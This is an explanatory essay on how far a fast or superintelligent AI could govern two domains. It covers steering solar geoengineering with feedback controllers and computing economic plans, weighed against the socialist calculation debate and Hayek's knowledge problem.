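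Real policies take longer because emissions fall gradually. Bjørn Samset and colleagues calculated in 2020 that if the world began deep cuts in carbon dioxide emissions that year, the effect on global temperature would not stand out from natural variation until the mid-2040s. Even if all carbon dioxide emissions had stopped overnight, the effect would not have stood out until about 2033.

A governor could learn sooner than that whether its policy was working. It could measure emissions from power stations within days and the carbon dioxide in the air within a few years. Satellites also measure how much more heat the Earth absorbs than it gives off, which changes before the temperature does. AI could combine these measurements better than people do now. But voters who had paid for the policy would still have hotter summers for decades, and faster computing would not bring the benefit sooner.

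### Steering a simulated climate

Solar geoengineering would act much faster. One proposal is to spray sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where it forms a haze that reflects sunlight. Mount Pinatubo's eruption did this in 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree within roughly a year. A government could adjust the haze every year, so it is the closest thing the climate has to a thermostat. Researchers have built automatic controllers for it but have run them only in computer models.

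*First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2017) described the best-known controller. Each simulated year, it measured the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It then adjusted the injections at four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south. It used the total amount to control the global average, the balance between north and south to control the difference between the hemispheres, and the balance between 15 and 30 degrees to control the difference between the equator and the poles.

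The controller started from a forecast of how much haze it would need and corrected the forecast as it went along. For the global average, the correction was

extra haze = 0.028 × (this year's error + the sum of all errors so far)

Suppose the world is 0.2 degrees too warm in the first year. The controller adds 0.028 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.011 units of haze, enough to cool the world by about 0.06 degrees. If it is still 0.2 degrees too warm a year later, the correction rises to 0.017 units, or 0.09 degrees of cooling, and it keeps rising until the error is gone. Kravitz and colleagues made these corrections gentle, with a response time of about five years, because reacting strongly to a delayed effect can cause swings.

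This arithmetic is simple enough to do on a pocket calculator, and it worked very well. In the scenario used, emissions were very high and the world would otherwise have warmed by nearly 5 degrees between 2020 and 2099. The controller kept the global average temperature within about 0.2 degrees of its 2020 level in a typical year, and the other two targets within 0.06 degrees. By the end it was injecting 51 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, and the haze was about two and a half times as thick as at its peak after the Pinatubo eruption. The controller had to maintain that haze permanently.

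The controller also corrected a bad forecast. Kravitz and colleagues had estimated the injections from ten-year test runs, but the Southern Ocean takes longer than that to cool, so they forecast far more sulfur for the Southern Hemisphere than the controller needed. A cleverer forecaster might have allowed for the slow ocean, but the controller did not have to because it adjusted the injections as temperatures changed.

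Although the controller held three averages steady, other parts of the climate changed. The haze reflects sunlight only when the sun is up, while greenhouse gases trap heat all year, so the far north had cooler summers and warmer winters than before. Total rainfall dropped below its 2020 level. No individual regional difference was large enough to rule out chance in a single simulation, so a real governor might need many years to learn which differences were real. The controller had no targets for some other effects, such as air pollution, which *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (2026) studies using simulations with the same kind of controller.

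The same controller can distribute sulfur very differently depending on the climate model. *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 Simulations* (Henry, Haywood and colleagues, 2023) tested one controller in an American model and a British one, starting in 2035 and aiming for 1.5 degrees above preindustrial temperatures. By 2070 it was putting 82 percent of the sulfur into the Southern Hemisphere in the American model and 27 percent in the British one. It met all three targets in the American model, but in the British one the Arctic stayed too warm. Spraying at 15 and at 30 degrees north had almost the same effect in the British model, so shifting sulfur between them achieved little. The two models also differed on rainfall over tropical land, even without geoengineering. A controller that keeps measuring can manage average temperatures without knowing which model is right, but it can't guarantee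 farmers in the tropics any particular amount of rain.

### What AI adds to the thermostat

More capable algorithms can aim for more than three averages. In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Quan, Koll and colleagues had a learning program set the haze at seven latitudes each month in a simplified climate model after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. The program had to preserve the whole pattern of temperature from pole to pole and the balance between rainfall and evaporation. It began by acting at random, and training reduced its total deviation from the target by about three quarters. When geoengineering began late, it also learned to vary the haze over time to cool the ocean faster.

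The program needed 34 practice runs of 30 years each, or 1,020 simulated years, to learn this. Speed helps greatly here because a fast computer can simulate a thousand years before anyone sprays anything. But each run began from the same conditions with the same emissions, and the program learned about the model rather than the Earth. Quan and colleagues compared the program only with a simple constant haze, so it may not be better than the pocket-calculator controller.

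Another recent experiment found that the controller's goal mattered more than how often it acted. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed a simulated ocean by 4 degrees and had an algorithm choose every eight days how much to cool five bands of it. The algorithm could not usefully look much further ahead, because its calculations of cause and effect were good up to two weeks and unreliable after four, as expected in a chaotic atmosphere. Its eight-day decisions still removed 92 percent of the warming over land for two years.

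Dubey and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adjusting the choices every eight days rather than fixing them at their long-run averages. Changing the goal had a large effect. An algorithm set to restore the average land temperature cooled the equator most strongly and dried out the tropics. One set to restore the temperature of each place also brought rainfall close to normal, although rainfall was not part of its goal. However, the experiment set ocean temperatures directly, so it left out the ocean's slow response, which is the main reason a real governor would have to wait.

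How long a superintelligent AI would wait for an answer depends on the question. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) compared five ways of spraying sulfur that all aim for the same global temperature but affect regions differently. A program trained to identify the strategy from a year of temperature, rainfall and sea ice data could do so reliably only 8 to 14 years after spraying began. Better analysis shortened the wait, since adding regional data to global averages made the strategies distinguishable in 2043 instead of 2049. Global temperature alone never distinguished them, because every strategy held it at the same level.

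Learning how the choice of strategy affects the regions takes a decade, although a satellite could show where the haze was much sooner. A country that blamed the governor for a drought might have to wait as long for an answer. Because there is only one atmosphere, the governor would have to try the five strategies one after another to compare them in practice, which could take half a century. It could compare them in simulations within days, but it would first have to decide which climate model to trust.

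## Computing a plan for a whole economy

Computing an economic plan gains more clearly from speed than any other part of governing. The figures needed to work out how much steel a country needs may be hard to collect, but once a planner has them, the rest is arithmetic and doesn't depend on a slow physical process such as an ocean cooling.

### Balancing inputs and outputs

Suppose an economy produces only energy and machinery. Making a dollar's worth of energy uses up 20 cents of energy and 40 cents of machinery. Making a dollar's worth of machinery uses up 30 cents of energy and 10 cents of machinery. Households want $50 billion worth of each. Producing exactly that much would leave them short, because the two industries would use up part of it.

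The economist Wassily Leontief, who published an early input–output table of the American economy in 1936, wrote such problems as

x = Ax + d

Here *x* is the total output of each industry, *A* is the table of what each industry uses up per dollar of output, and *d* is what households want. In billions of dollars, the example becomes

energy = 0.2 × energy + 0.3 × machinery + 50

machinery = 0.4 × energy + 0.1 × machinery + 50

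The answer is 100 of each. Industry uses up half of it, and households get the other half.

A planner can also find this answer by repeated addition. Households need 50 of each good. Producing that 50 uses up another 25 of each, producing the 25 uses up 12.5, and so on:

50 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 100

Fifteen rounds give the answer to four digits. The method works for any economy whose industries can produce more than they use up.

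### Ten million products

Real economies have far more products. The economist Alec Nove put the Soviet Union's at about 12 million in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe. The textbook way to solve *n* equations, called elimination, takes about ⅔n³ operations. For ten million products that is

⅔ × (10⁷)³ ≈ 7 × 10²⁰

At 10¹⁸ operations a second, which the fastest supercomputers now exceed, this takes about eleven minutes.

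Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, argued that planners could already do the calculation on the computers of the day, if they chose a better method. They estimated how long a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would need:

| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 10²¹ | 1.5 million years |
| Repeated rounds, full table | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 years |
| Repeated rounds, skipping the zeros | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |

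The last method is so much faster because nearly all the entries in a real table are zero. A loaf of bread needs flour, yeast and an oven, but no ball bearings go directly into it. Cottrell and Cockshott assumed 100 direct inputs per product and 20 rounds. A good laptop could now do the same calculation in about a minute.

Cottrell and Cockshott were answering Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that without market prices for factories and materials, nobody could compare the countless ways of producing things. They proposed comparing them by hours of labor, since the calculation that balances the plan also gives the total labor in every product. They wanted shoppers' choices to guide which consumer goods the economy makes. They accepted that their method was impractical when Mises wrote. Even in 1960, the first Soviet input–output model covered only 157 products.

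Some estimates that planning is impossible also rest on a poor choice of method. *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023) discusses Engelhardt's earlier estimate that the world's top 500 supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to compute how to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people. Cottrell replied in 2021 that the method behind this estimate scales badly and does not fit the problem. He proposed one that could run on a single machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

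### Choosing a plan

Planners can use balancing to work out what a plan requires, but only after someone has decided what households will get and how to make it. In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a method for making such choices, now called linear programming, after a plywood producer asked him how to divide work among its machines.

Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labor and 60 planks. A chair takes one hour and one plank, and a table takes two hours and one plank. The planners value a chair at 30 and a table at 50. With *c* chairs and *t* tables, they want to maximize

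30c + 50t

subject to

c + 2t ≤ 100 (hours)

c + t ≤ 60 (planks)

The best plan is 20 chairs and 40 tables, worth 2,600. It uses all the hours and all the planks.

With one more hour, the workshop could make a table instead of a chair and gain 20. With one more plank, it could make two extra chairs and one table fewer, and gain 10. These gains are the shadow prices of an hour and a plank. They belong to the plan itself, and no one has to buy or sell anything for them to exist. At these prices the materials and labor for a chair cost 30 and those for a table cost 50, exactly what each is worth. All the available hours and planks together cost

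100 × 20 + 60 × 10 = 2,600

so no mix of chairs and tables can be worth more than 2,600, which proves that the plan is the best one.

Shadow prices also let people make decisions without seeing the whole plan. If someone designs a stool that takes half an hour and one plank to make, it costs 20, and the workshop should make it only if the planners value it at more than that. Some Soviet economists therefore hoped that planners could publish the prices and leave the other decisions to factories. But as far as anyone knew in 2012, computing the right prices is as hard as computing the plan (Shalizi 2012, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*).

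### Shalizi on scale

In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi objected that Cockshott's method solves only the balancing problem. It assumes that planners have already decided how much of everything to produce and chosen one way to make each product. Adding up the inputs is then easy, but planners would have to do it many times while searching for a good plan. This is a fair criticism of the 17-minute figure, which leaves out the time needed to choose a plan.

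Choosing takes longer, and the time grows faster. For the best general methods of 2012, the guaranteed number of steps grew with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of quantities to decide. Shalizi generously imagined a computer that could plan 12 million products in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat them as different goods. With only a thousand locations there are 12 billion quantities, and the time becomes

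1,000^3.5 ≈ 30 billion seconds ≈ 1,000 years

A computer a million times faster would finish in about nine hours. If the plan needed a million locations instead of a thousand, that faster computer would take 30 million years. Accepting a rougher plan would save little time, because the computing time depends only weakly on how close the plan must be to the best one.

These are guarantees for the worst case, and real problems are often easier. Planning would be much faster if the economy split into parts that did not affect one another. Shalizi doubted that it splits this way, since nearly everything needs labor. Planners could give each part to a separate computer anyway and ignore most of the links between the parts. Each computer would then behave much like a firm, and together they would form something close to a market.

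### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians have since improved on the 3.5th power. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed that solving a linear program takes roughly as long as multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) of the same size. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reached n^2.37.

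In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps. In November it proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). If linear programs also took n^2.25 steps, Shalizi's thousand years would shrink to about two months.

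That saving is only theoretical. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for the October result but calls it "galactic", because the constant factors that the formula leaves out are enormous. Maier expects no change to practical computing. The theorem also concerns multiplying tables full of nonzero numbers, while planners need to balance a table that is mostly zeros, which never requires multiplying two tables. For ten million products, balancing such a table takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, whereas multiplying two full tables takes at least 2.8 × 10¹⁵ multiplications by any method.

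### Half a steel mill

Linear programming assumes that planners can mix any two workable plans. If a factory can make 10,000 diapers and 2,000 towels, or 2,000 diapers and 10,000 towels, it can also make 6,000 of each. But planners can't always mix plans this way, because half a steel mill makes no steel and, as Shalizi notes, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however few people are on board. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, and no general method solves them quickly.

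Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible plans. A government deciding which of 100 factories to build has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to choose from, about 10³⁰. Checking them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 40,000 years. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more factories in the same time.

But good mathematics can avoid most of the checking. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. Airlines use similar methods to schedule planes and crews, and usually settle for a plan close to the best. A superintelligent planner would probably find better shortcuts, which would help far more than raw speed.

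Uncertainty about the future multiplies possibilities in the same way. Suppose oil can be cheap, normal or expensive in each quarter. A five-year plan that says what to do in every case has to cover

3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

different histories. If export demand can also be low, normal or high, there are 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. A computer a million times faster could extend the simpler plan by only about three years. Planners can save work by treating histories alike if they lead to the same situation, since it may not matter how the oil tanks came to be half full. But an economy with just 20 important stocks, each at one of ten levels, can be in 10²⁰ situations.

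A practical alternative is to plan for the future that seems most likely and revise the plan often. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes a system that makes a plan for each day of the coming year and redoes it every night with new data. Factories would report how their needs change as they produce more, so the system would not have to assume that doubling output doubles every input. In simulations, ordinary computers could easily plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 consumer goods. However, a planner who prepares only for the expected future has no reason to store fuel for a shock.

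### Markets cannot escape the arithmetic

Markets do not necessarily solve the problems that defeat planners. In economic theory, an ideal market reaches prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once. Sometimes a computer can find these prices quickly, for example when a rise in the price of one good always makes people buy more of the others. Finding them is much harder when people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In 2006 Bruno Codenotti and colleagues proved that finding the prices in such an economy is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in any two-player game, for which no fast general method is known. Finding the prices that leave people best off overall is also NP-hard, like the hardest routing and scheduling problems.

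These results apply to any procedure, including millions of people haggling. A computer could in principle copy every step the traders take, so if no computer can reliably find the prices quickly, neither can the traders. In real markets, people trade without having found these prices, and shops run out of some things and mark down others.

Shalizi cites work by Robert Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can get close to an equilibrium faster than any known central method can. Which equilibrium they reach depends on who trades with whom first, and it may not be a good one. Factories that can't be divided into smaller ones also cause trouble for markets, because a steel mill that is cheap to run only at full size can drive out its competitors and then raise its prices. The hardness results therefore rule out both a perfect market and a perfect planner, but they do not show whether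 an imperfect market or an imperfect planner does better.

### What to maximize

The workshop's planners had to decide for themselves that a chair was worth 30 and a table 50, because no algorithm could have supplied those values. A national plan with 12 billion quantities needs 12 billion such values, which would take a person 380 years to choose at one per second. Kantorovich avoided the problem by fixing the proportions in advance, such as three diapers for every towel, and producing as many sets as possible, but somebody still has to choose the proportions.

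Shalizi thought this was as serious as the computing problem. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, guided partly by their own values. A dictator couldn't supply those details either, having no more opinions about goods like towels than anyone else. Shalizi added that relying on markets is also a choice of values, since they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money.

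An AI governor could fill in the 12 billion values quickly, perhaps by studying what people buy and say. The values would still be guesses about what people want, and no citizen could check more than a few of them. Samothrakis reduces the task by planning only necessities, such as food, shelter and electricity, on which people's priorities are fairly similar. The system judges a plan by its largest shortfall in any good for any group of citizens. This needs far fewer values, but judging plans by the worst shortfall is still a moral choice, and people who care more about the average than about the worst-off would choose differently.

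### A planner against simulated markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two markets in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner had imperfect data on demand, balanced the economy with Leontief's equation and gave priority to essential goods. In the markets, 140 firms adjusted their output over ten rounds as prices rose and fell. One market also had measures to smooth prices and cushion shortages. A separate program then scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution.

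The planner beat both markets every time, with an average loss of 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market and 0.31 for the other. In five further economies, the average losses were 0.11, 0.27 and 0.31. A search for conditions under which the planner would do worse than the better market found none.

Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence for planning, and lists features of the test that favored the planner:

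- The planner used the table of what each industry needs from the others, but firms did not have to buy inputs at all and could not use the table to coordinate.
- The program assigned firms to industries at random. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and no firm could enter them.
- The planner had a rule to meet at least 94 percent of the demand for essential goods where capacity allowed, and the scoring rewarded exactly that. The markets had no such rule.
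- The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance.
- The scoring compared the planner's total output with what households wanted, although industries need part of that output themselves. In the energy and machinery example, this would be like counting 100 of each good as available to households when they receive only 50.
- Most of the further economies were of the same types as the first ten.

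The empty industries alone could explain much of the gap. Fernández Salguero ran another hundred economies and the planner won in all of them, but those runs were lopsided in the same way. He expects that the planner would probably not win every time in a fairer test.

### What remains once the data are in

In the same benchmark, balancing 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second, and Fernández Salguero concludes that computation is no longer the main obstacle to planning. This is clearly right for balancing. A governor with accurate data could balance ten million products many times a day and choose among recipes for millions of goods within minutes. It could find good, though not always provably best, answers to many problems with indivisible factories. It could not work out in advance what to do in every possible future, and it would still need someone to decide what the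 plan should achieve.

Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, report that today's followers of Mises and Hayek think advances in computing make no difference to the case against socialism. If they mean that faster computers would not help planners at all, they go too far, because faster computers turn a million-year calculation into a short one. But these critics mainly doubt that planners could ever fill in the table. In *A startling quotation from Engels*, a mailing-list discussion, one participant mentions work on linear programs with a billion variables. Another replies that someone would first have to define a billion goods, including thousands of kinds of apples, and update the list as new goods appeared.

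## Getting the knowledge a planner needs

To fill in the table, a planner would have to know what every workshop could make, what each machine would be worth in some other use, and what people will want next month. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether anybody could find all this out.

### Mises on building a railroad

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railroad. The line would make some goods cheaper to move, but building it would take labor, iron, coal and machinery. A private builder adds up their prices and compares the total with the expected savings. If bridge builders have a more valuable use for the iron, they have already bid up its price, and the railroad looks like a bad investment.

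Mises accepted that people under socialism could still trade consumer goods. Smokers might swap five cigarettes for a cigar, which would show the state what each was worth to them. But if the state owns every mine and mill, nobody buys or sells iron ore or locomotives, so these have no price. Mises thought it would not help for the state's coal branch to bill its iron branch, because a real price needs separate owners. His followers in the Austrian School of economics still argue this way. *The Calculation Debate in a New Century* (Truitt and Busk, 2026) summarizes their view that nobody can tell whether a project is worth its cost unless people can sell capital.

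Cottrell and Cockshott later proposed counting hours of labor instead, but Mises had already described a problem with this. Suppose two goods each take ten hours of work, including the work of getting the materials, but one uses twice as much of a scarce ore. Counting only hours would value them equally, ignoring the extra ore.

But the workshop with 100 hours of labor and 60 planks shows that Mises claimed too much. Its shadow prices give the right value for a plank even though nobody trades planks. Mises also relied partly on the limits of the human mind, which he thought too weak to grasp the importance of every good used in production. That objection would not apply to a superintelligent AI, but the AI would still have to find out what every workshop in the country could do with one more plank.

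### Lange's trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with raising the problem, but replied in 1936 that planners could find the right prices without solving any equations. A planning board would announce a price for every machine and material. State firms would produce as cheaply as they could, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over.

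Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars, mills make 3*p* tonnes of steel and users want 100 − 2*p*. The board starts at $10, where users want 80 tonnes and the mills make only 30. If it raises the price by 10 cents for each missing tonne, the price goes to $15, then $17.50, then $18.75, and approaches $20, where the mills make the 60 tonnes that users want. If it uses 50 cents instead, the price jumps to $35, and the same rule, applied to the surplus, then cuts it below zero. Even the 10-cent rule needs several rounds, and each lasts as long as firms take to respond. Hayek thought the method might work if conditions stayed the same for long periods, but in practice they keep changing.

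In 1967, in "The Computer and the Market", Lange wrote that his task would now be much simpler, because a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". He still saw uses for the market, which already distributed consumer goods in socialist countries and could handle problems too big for the computers of the time. His confidence had wavered over the years. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange promised in the autumn of 1940 to answer a sharp critique by Hayek, but took a quarter of a century to do so. When a publisher asked for a new edition of his work on socialism in 1945, he declined because his views had changed too much.

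Soviet planners had a similar idea. According to the Cosmos Institute, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network in 1962 to run the economy, at a cost of more than a trillion dollars in today's money. The government never built it.

### Hayek's man on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever has all the facts that a plan depends on. If it did, he wrote, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic". He was thinking mainly of knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, rather than the knowledge in textbooks. For example, one person knows that a machine stands idle on Thursdays, a shipper makes a living by filling the empty holds of cargo ships, and an estate agent knows which houses are about to come up for sale. Such facts change daily. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because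 things change, so a planner with last month's figures would lack the facts that mattered.

His best-known example is tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from $20 to $25 a kilo. A cannery switches to another material, while an electronics firm with no good substitute keeps buying. Neither needs to know that a mine has closed. A planner ordering the same cut in tin use would have to know what each firm could use instead and what switching would cost.

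Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same solution as a market. He thought even this mind would attach a value to each resource and adjust those values as things changed, because reworking the whole plan for every small change would be too much trouble. A governor might therefore use prices internally even if it had abolished every market.

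People who invoke Hayek today often conflate three claims: the facts a planner needs are scattered, some of them are tacit, and some do not exist until rival firms try things. AI affects each of these differently.

### Scattered facts

The economics commentator Martin Sandbu argues that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time, in a *Financial Times* article excerpted in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). The economist Craig Pirrong's reply, Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, quotes Sandbu's boldest claim, that AI might do without price information altogether by predicting who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost, better than prices could.

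Sending the facts to one place is no longer difficult. If each of a country's 30 million businesses filed a thousand-word report every hour, each hour's reports would come to about 180 gigabytes, which a fast optical link could carry in 15 seconds. One person would need about 230 years to read them, so an AI's speed is a large advantage here. Hayek objected that statistics lose important details because a central office has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. That objection is weaker against a machine that reads every report, because it doesn't need to lump them together.

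Pirrong objects that the reports would contain only a small part of what people use to decide. How much pay someone would give up for a free afternoon is private and may change from day to day. Conditions at work also change, as when a machine breaks or a worker finds a better way to use it. He adds that AI is bound by the history it learned from, while information "flows like a river". This last point applies mainly to a system that receives nothing new after its training, and even today's models can read this morning's reports.

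The rest is harder to dismiss. However intelligent the AI at the center is, it can't learn that the cartons at the back of a warehouse are damp unless a person or sensor notices, although cameras are getting cheaper and a superintelligent AI would know where to put them. Pirrong also points out that companies struggle to learn what their own employees know. Part of the reason is that employees may prefer not to tell them, and even a clever governor could receive false reports.

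### Know-how nobody can put into words

Even an honest and complete report would leave out some knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how.

The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses from his posture and the rhythm of his speech that all is not well. She could not list the cues, so she could not send them to a planner.

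AI has weakened the general argument, because a system can learn a skill from examples without anyone describing it. Computers now drive cars, which takes a skill that Polanyi thought no theory of the motorcar could replace. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported on more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The assistant helped its users solve 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Most of the gain went to less skilled and less experienced workers, which suggests the system had learned some of what the best agents did and passed it on.

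The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a narrow physical task, while the manager interprets another person's intentions. It also argues that training data can never contain everything, because someone first decides what to record. A bank might keep the transcript and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake. This is a good objection to training a model on old files, but it is weaker against an AI that attends the meeting, chooses what to look at and asks its own questions. An AI that surpassed people at everything would judge the borrower's intentions at least as well as the manager does, given the same access to him.

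The main difficulty is getting access to this knowledge. The manager knows the town because she lives there and people tell her things. The planner would need something like her in every town, and a borrower might say less to a machine that also set his taxes and supplied his raw materials.

### A model of when to centralize

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what would follow if AI did overcome these obstacles. They model a firm, such as a chain of cafes, with a headquarters and local managers. To be worth anything, each cafe needs its premises, its ovens and someone's knowledge of the neighborhood. No contract can cover everything the managers might do, so how hard they work to learn local tastes depends on the share of the profit they expect to negotiate later. A manager who owns her cafe can negotiate a larger share because she could carry on without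 headquarters.

While the knowledge is only in the manager's head, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens. It can't use them without her, and she has less reason to learn if she doesn't own them. Together they do best if she owns the cafe, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's conclusion. Once AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge. It can then coordinate the cafes, for instance by sending one branch's spare staff to another.

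Four quantities decide whether it should:

- λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafe with others.
- α is the share of that effort's value, measured without coordination, that the manager could realize alone.
- *N* is the number of cafes.
- *K* is the number that headquarters has the capacity to process.

Central ownership multiplies the value of effort by λ, but only at the *K* cafes that headquarters can process. Local ownership leaves it at its ordinary level at all *N* cafes and adds what each manager could earn alone. If the cafes are alike, central ownership is better when

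K × λ > N × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

or, dividing by *K*,

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafes, λ has to exceed these values:

| Cafes headquarters can process | Managers can do little alone (α = 0.2) | Managers can do most things alone (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If headquarters can process only ten cafes, coordination has to make effort twelve times as valuable to justify central ownership. If it can process all of them, a gain of just over 20 percent is enough. An AI that can hold the whole firm in its working memory could therefore make central ownership worthwhile, even if it is no better than the manager at running a cafe.

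The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better at lower values. The top row probably exaggerates the case for local ownership. In the model, if headquarters owns a cafe but lacks the capacity to process its information, the cafe gets nothing from working with headquarters, whereas a real chain would let the manager run the cafe or sell it to her. The model also gives every cafe the same gain from coordination, however many others headquarters coordinates it with. A national planner would have to coordinate businesses as different as dentists and shipyards, and many of these links may bring very little gain.

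This model also describes a firm, and even large firms that plan a great deal internally rely on the market around them. A cafe chain buys its coffee at market prices, can see from its profits whether central control was a mistake, and can lose customers to competitors if it was. A government that planned the whole economy would have no outside market to set prices or check its decisions.

The argument would change again if AI surpassed people at everything. The case for local ownership in the model depends on giving managers a reason to work, but an AI might need no share of the profit, and every branch could have a copy. Until then, once headquarters has recorded what the manager knows and taken over the cafe, she has less reason to learn what the neighborhood will want next year. The recorded knowledge then goes out of date unless the AI can renew it without her.

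### What happened in shops

Retailers have been centralizing in this way for decades. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, how much to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said a store manager's job was to execute the plan, "not to plan". In 1987 Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite, so central managers could see what each store sold and decide what it would stock.

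Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that single-store firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007, and that the four largest retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Other studies find that firms investing heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. These findings fit the model, but big chains also buy more cheaply and borrow more easily, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from moving knowledge to headquarters.

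Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that could keep decisions local. People still read faces well, and they handle rare cases better than AI, which has few examples of them to learn from. They concede that this argument assumes people will stay better at such tasks, and that it would matter less as AI improved. Two other forces would remain even if machines made every decision. Signals take time to travel, so a machine that has to react in milliseconds must act on its own. Nobody can foresee every situation, so local machines may need the authority to deal with surprises. The law may also require a human to decide, and people may want a human judge or pilot.

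They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. But they add that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, and a rapid change in technology would be such a period. Knowledge can also flow the other way. If AI makes headquarters' expertise just as easy to copy, an independent cafe could have a planner as good as Walmart's.

### Facts that nobody has yet

A planner that recorded everything people know would still lack the facts nobody has discovered yet. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture translated as Hayek (2002), describes competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. When a firm opens a shop in a side street, nobody knows whether customers will come, but within a few months the firm and its rivals find out.

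Israel Kirzner, another Austrian School economist, emphasized alertness, the ability to notice an opportunity nobody was looking for. The Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who buys a five-dollar toy to calm her teething child. The toy is a clear plastic container with marbles inside, and she could have made one from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but didn't think to use them.

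This story is a stronger objection to a planner that only stores facts than to an AI. An assistant with a list of what was in the kitchen could have suggested the marbles at once. A fast AI should be very good at searching known facts for combinations that people have missed. Kirzner might reply that the assistant would already have to be looking for toys, whereas an alert person notices things without having set out to find them. But that difference matters less if a machine has time to look for almost everything.

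The Cosmos Institute's better example is the Walkman. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it in 1979 despite objections within the company and surveys that had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The institute argues that no amount of data on what people said they wanted would have led to it, because people came to want it partly by seeing it. That is probably true of survey answers, but Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he guessed correctly from that. A superintelligent AI might make such guesses more often than he did, but it could not confirm by thinking alone which of them were right.

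### An AI that runs its own trials

A planner could test its guesses by running trials, as large companies already do. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a small change to how the Bing search engine displayed advertisements. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it on some users. According to Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke (2017), the change raised revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. They also report that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested did any good. A central authority can therefore learn from trials, but even the people who know a product best are poor at predicting which ideas will work.

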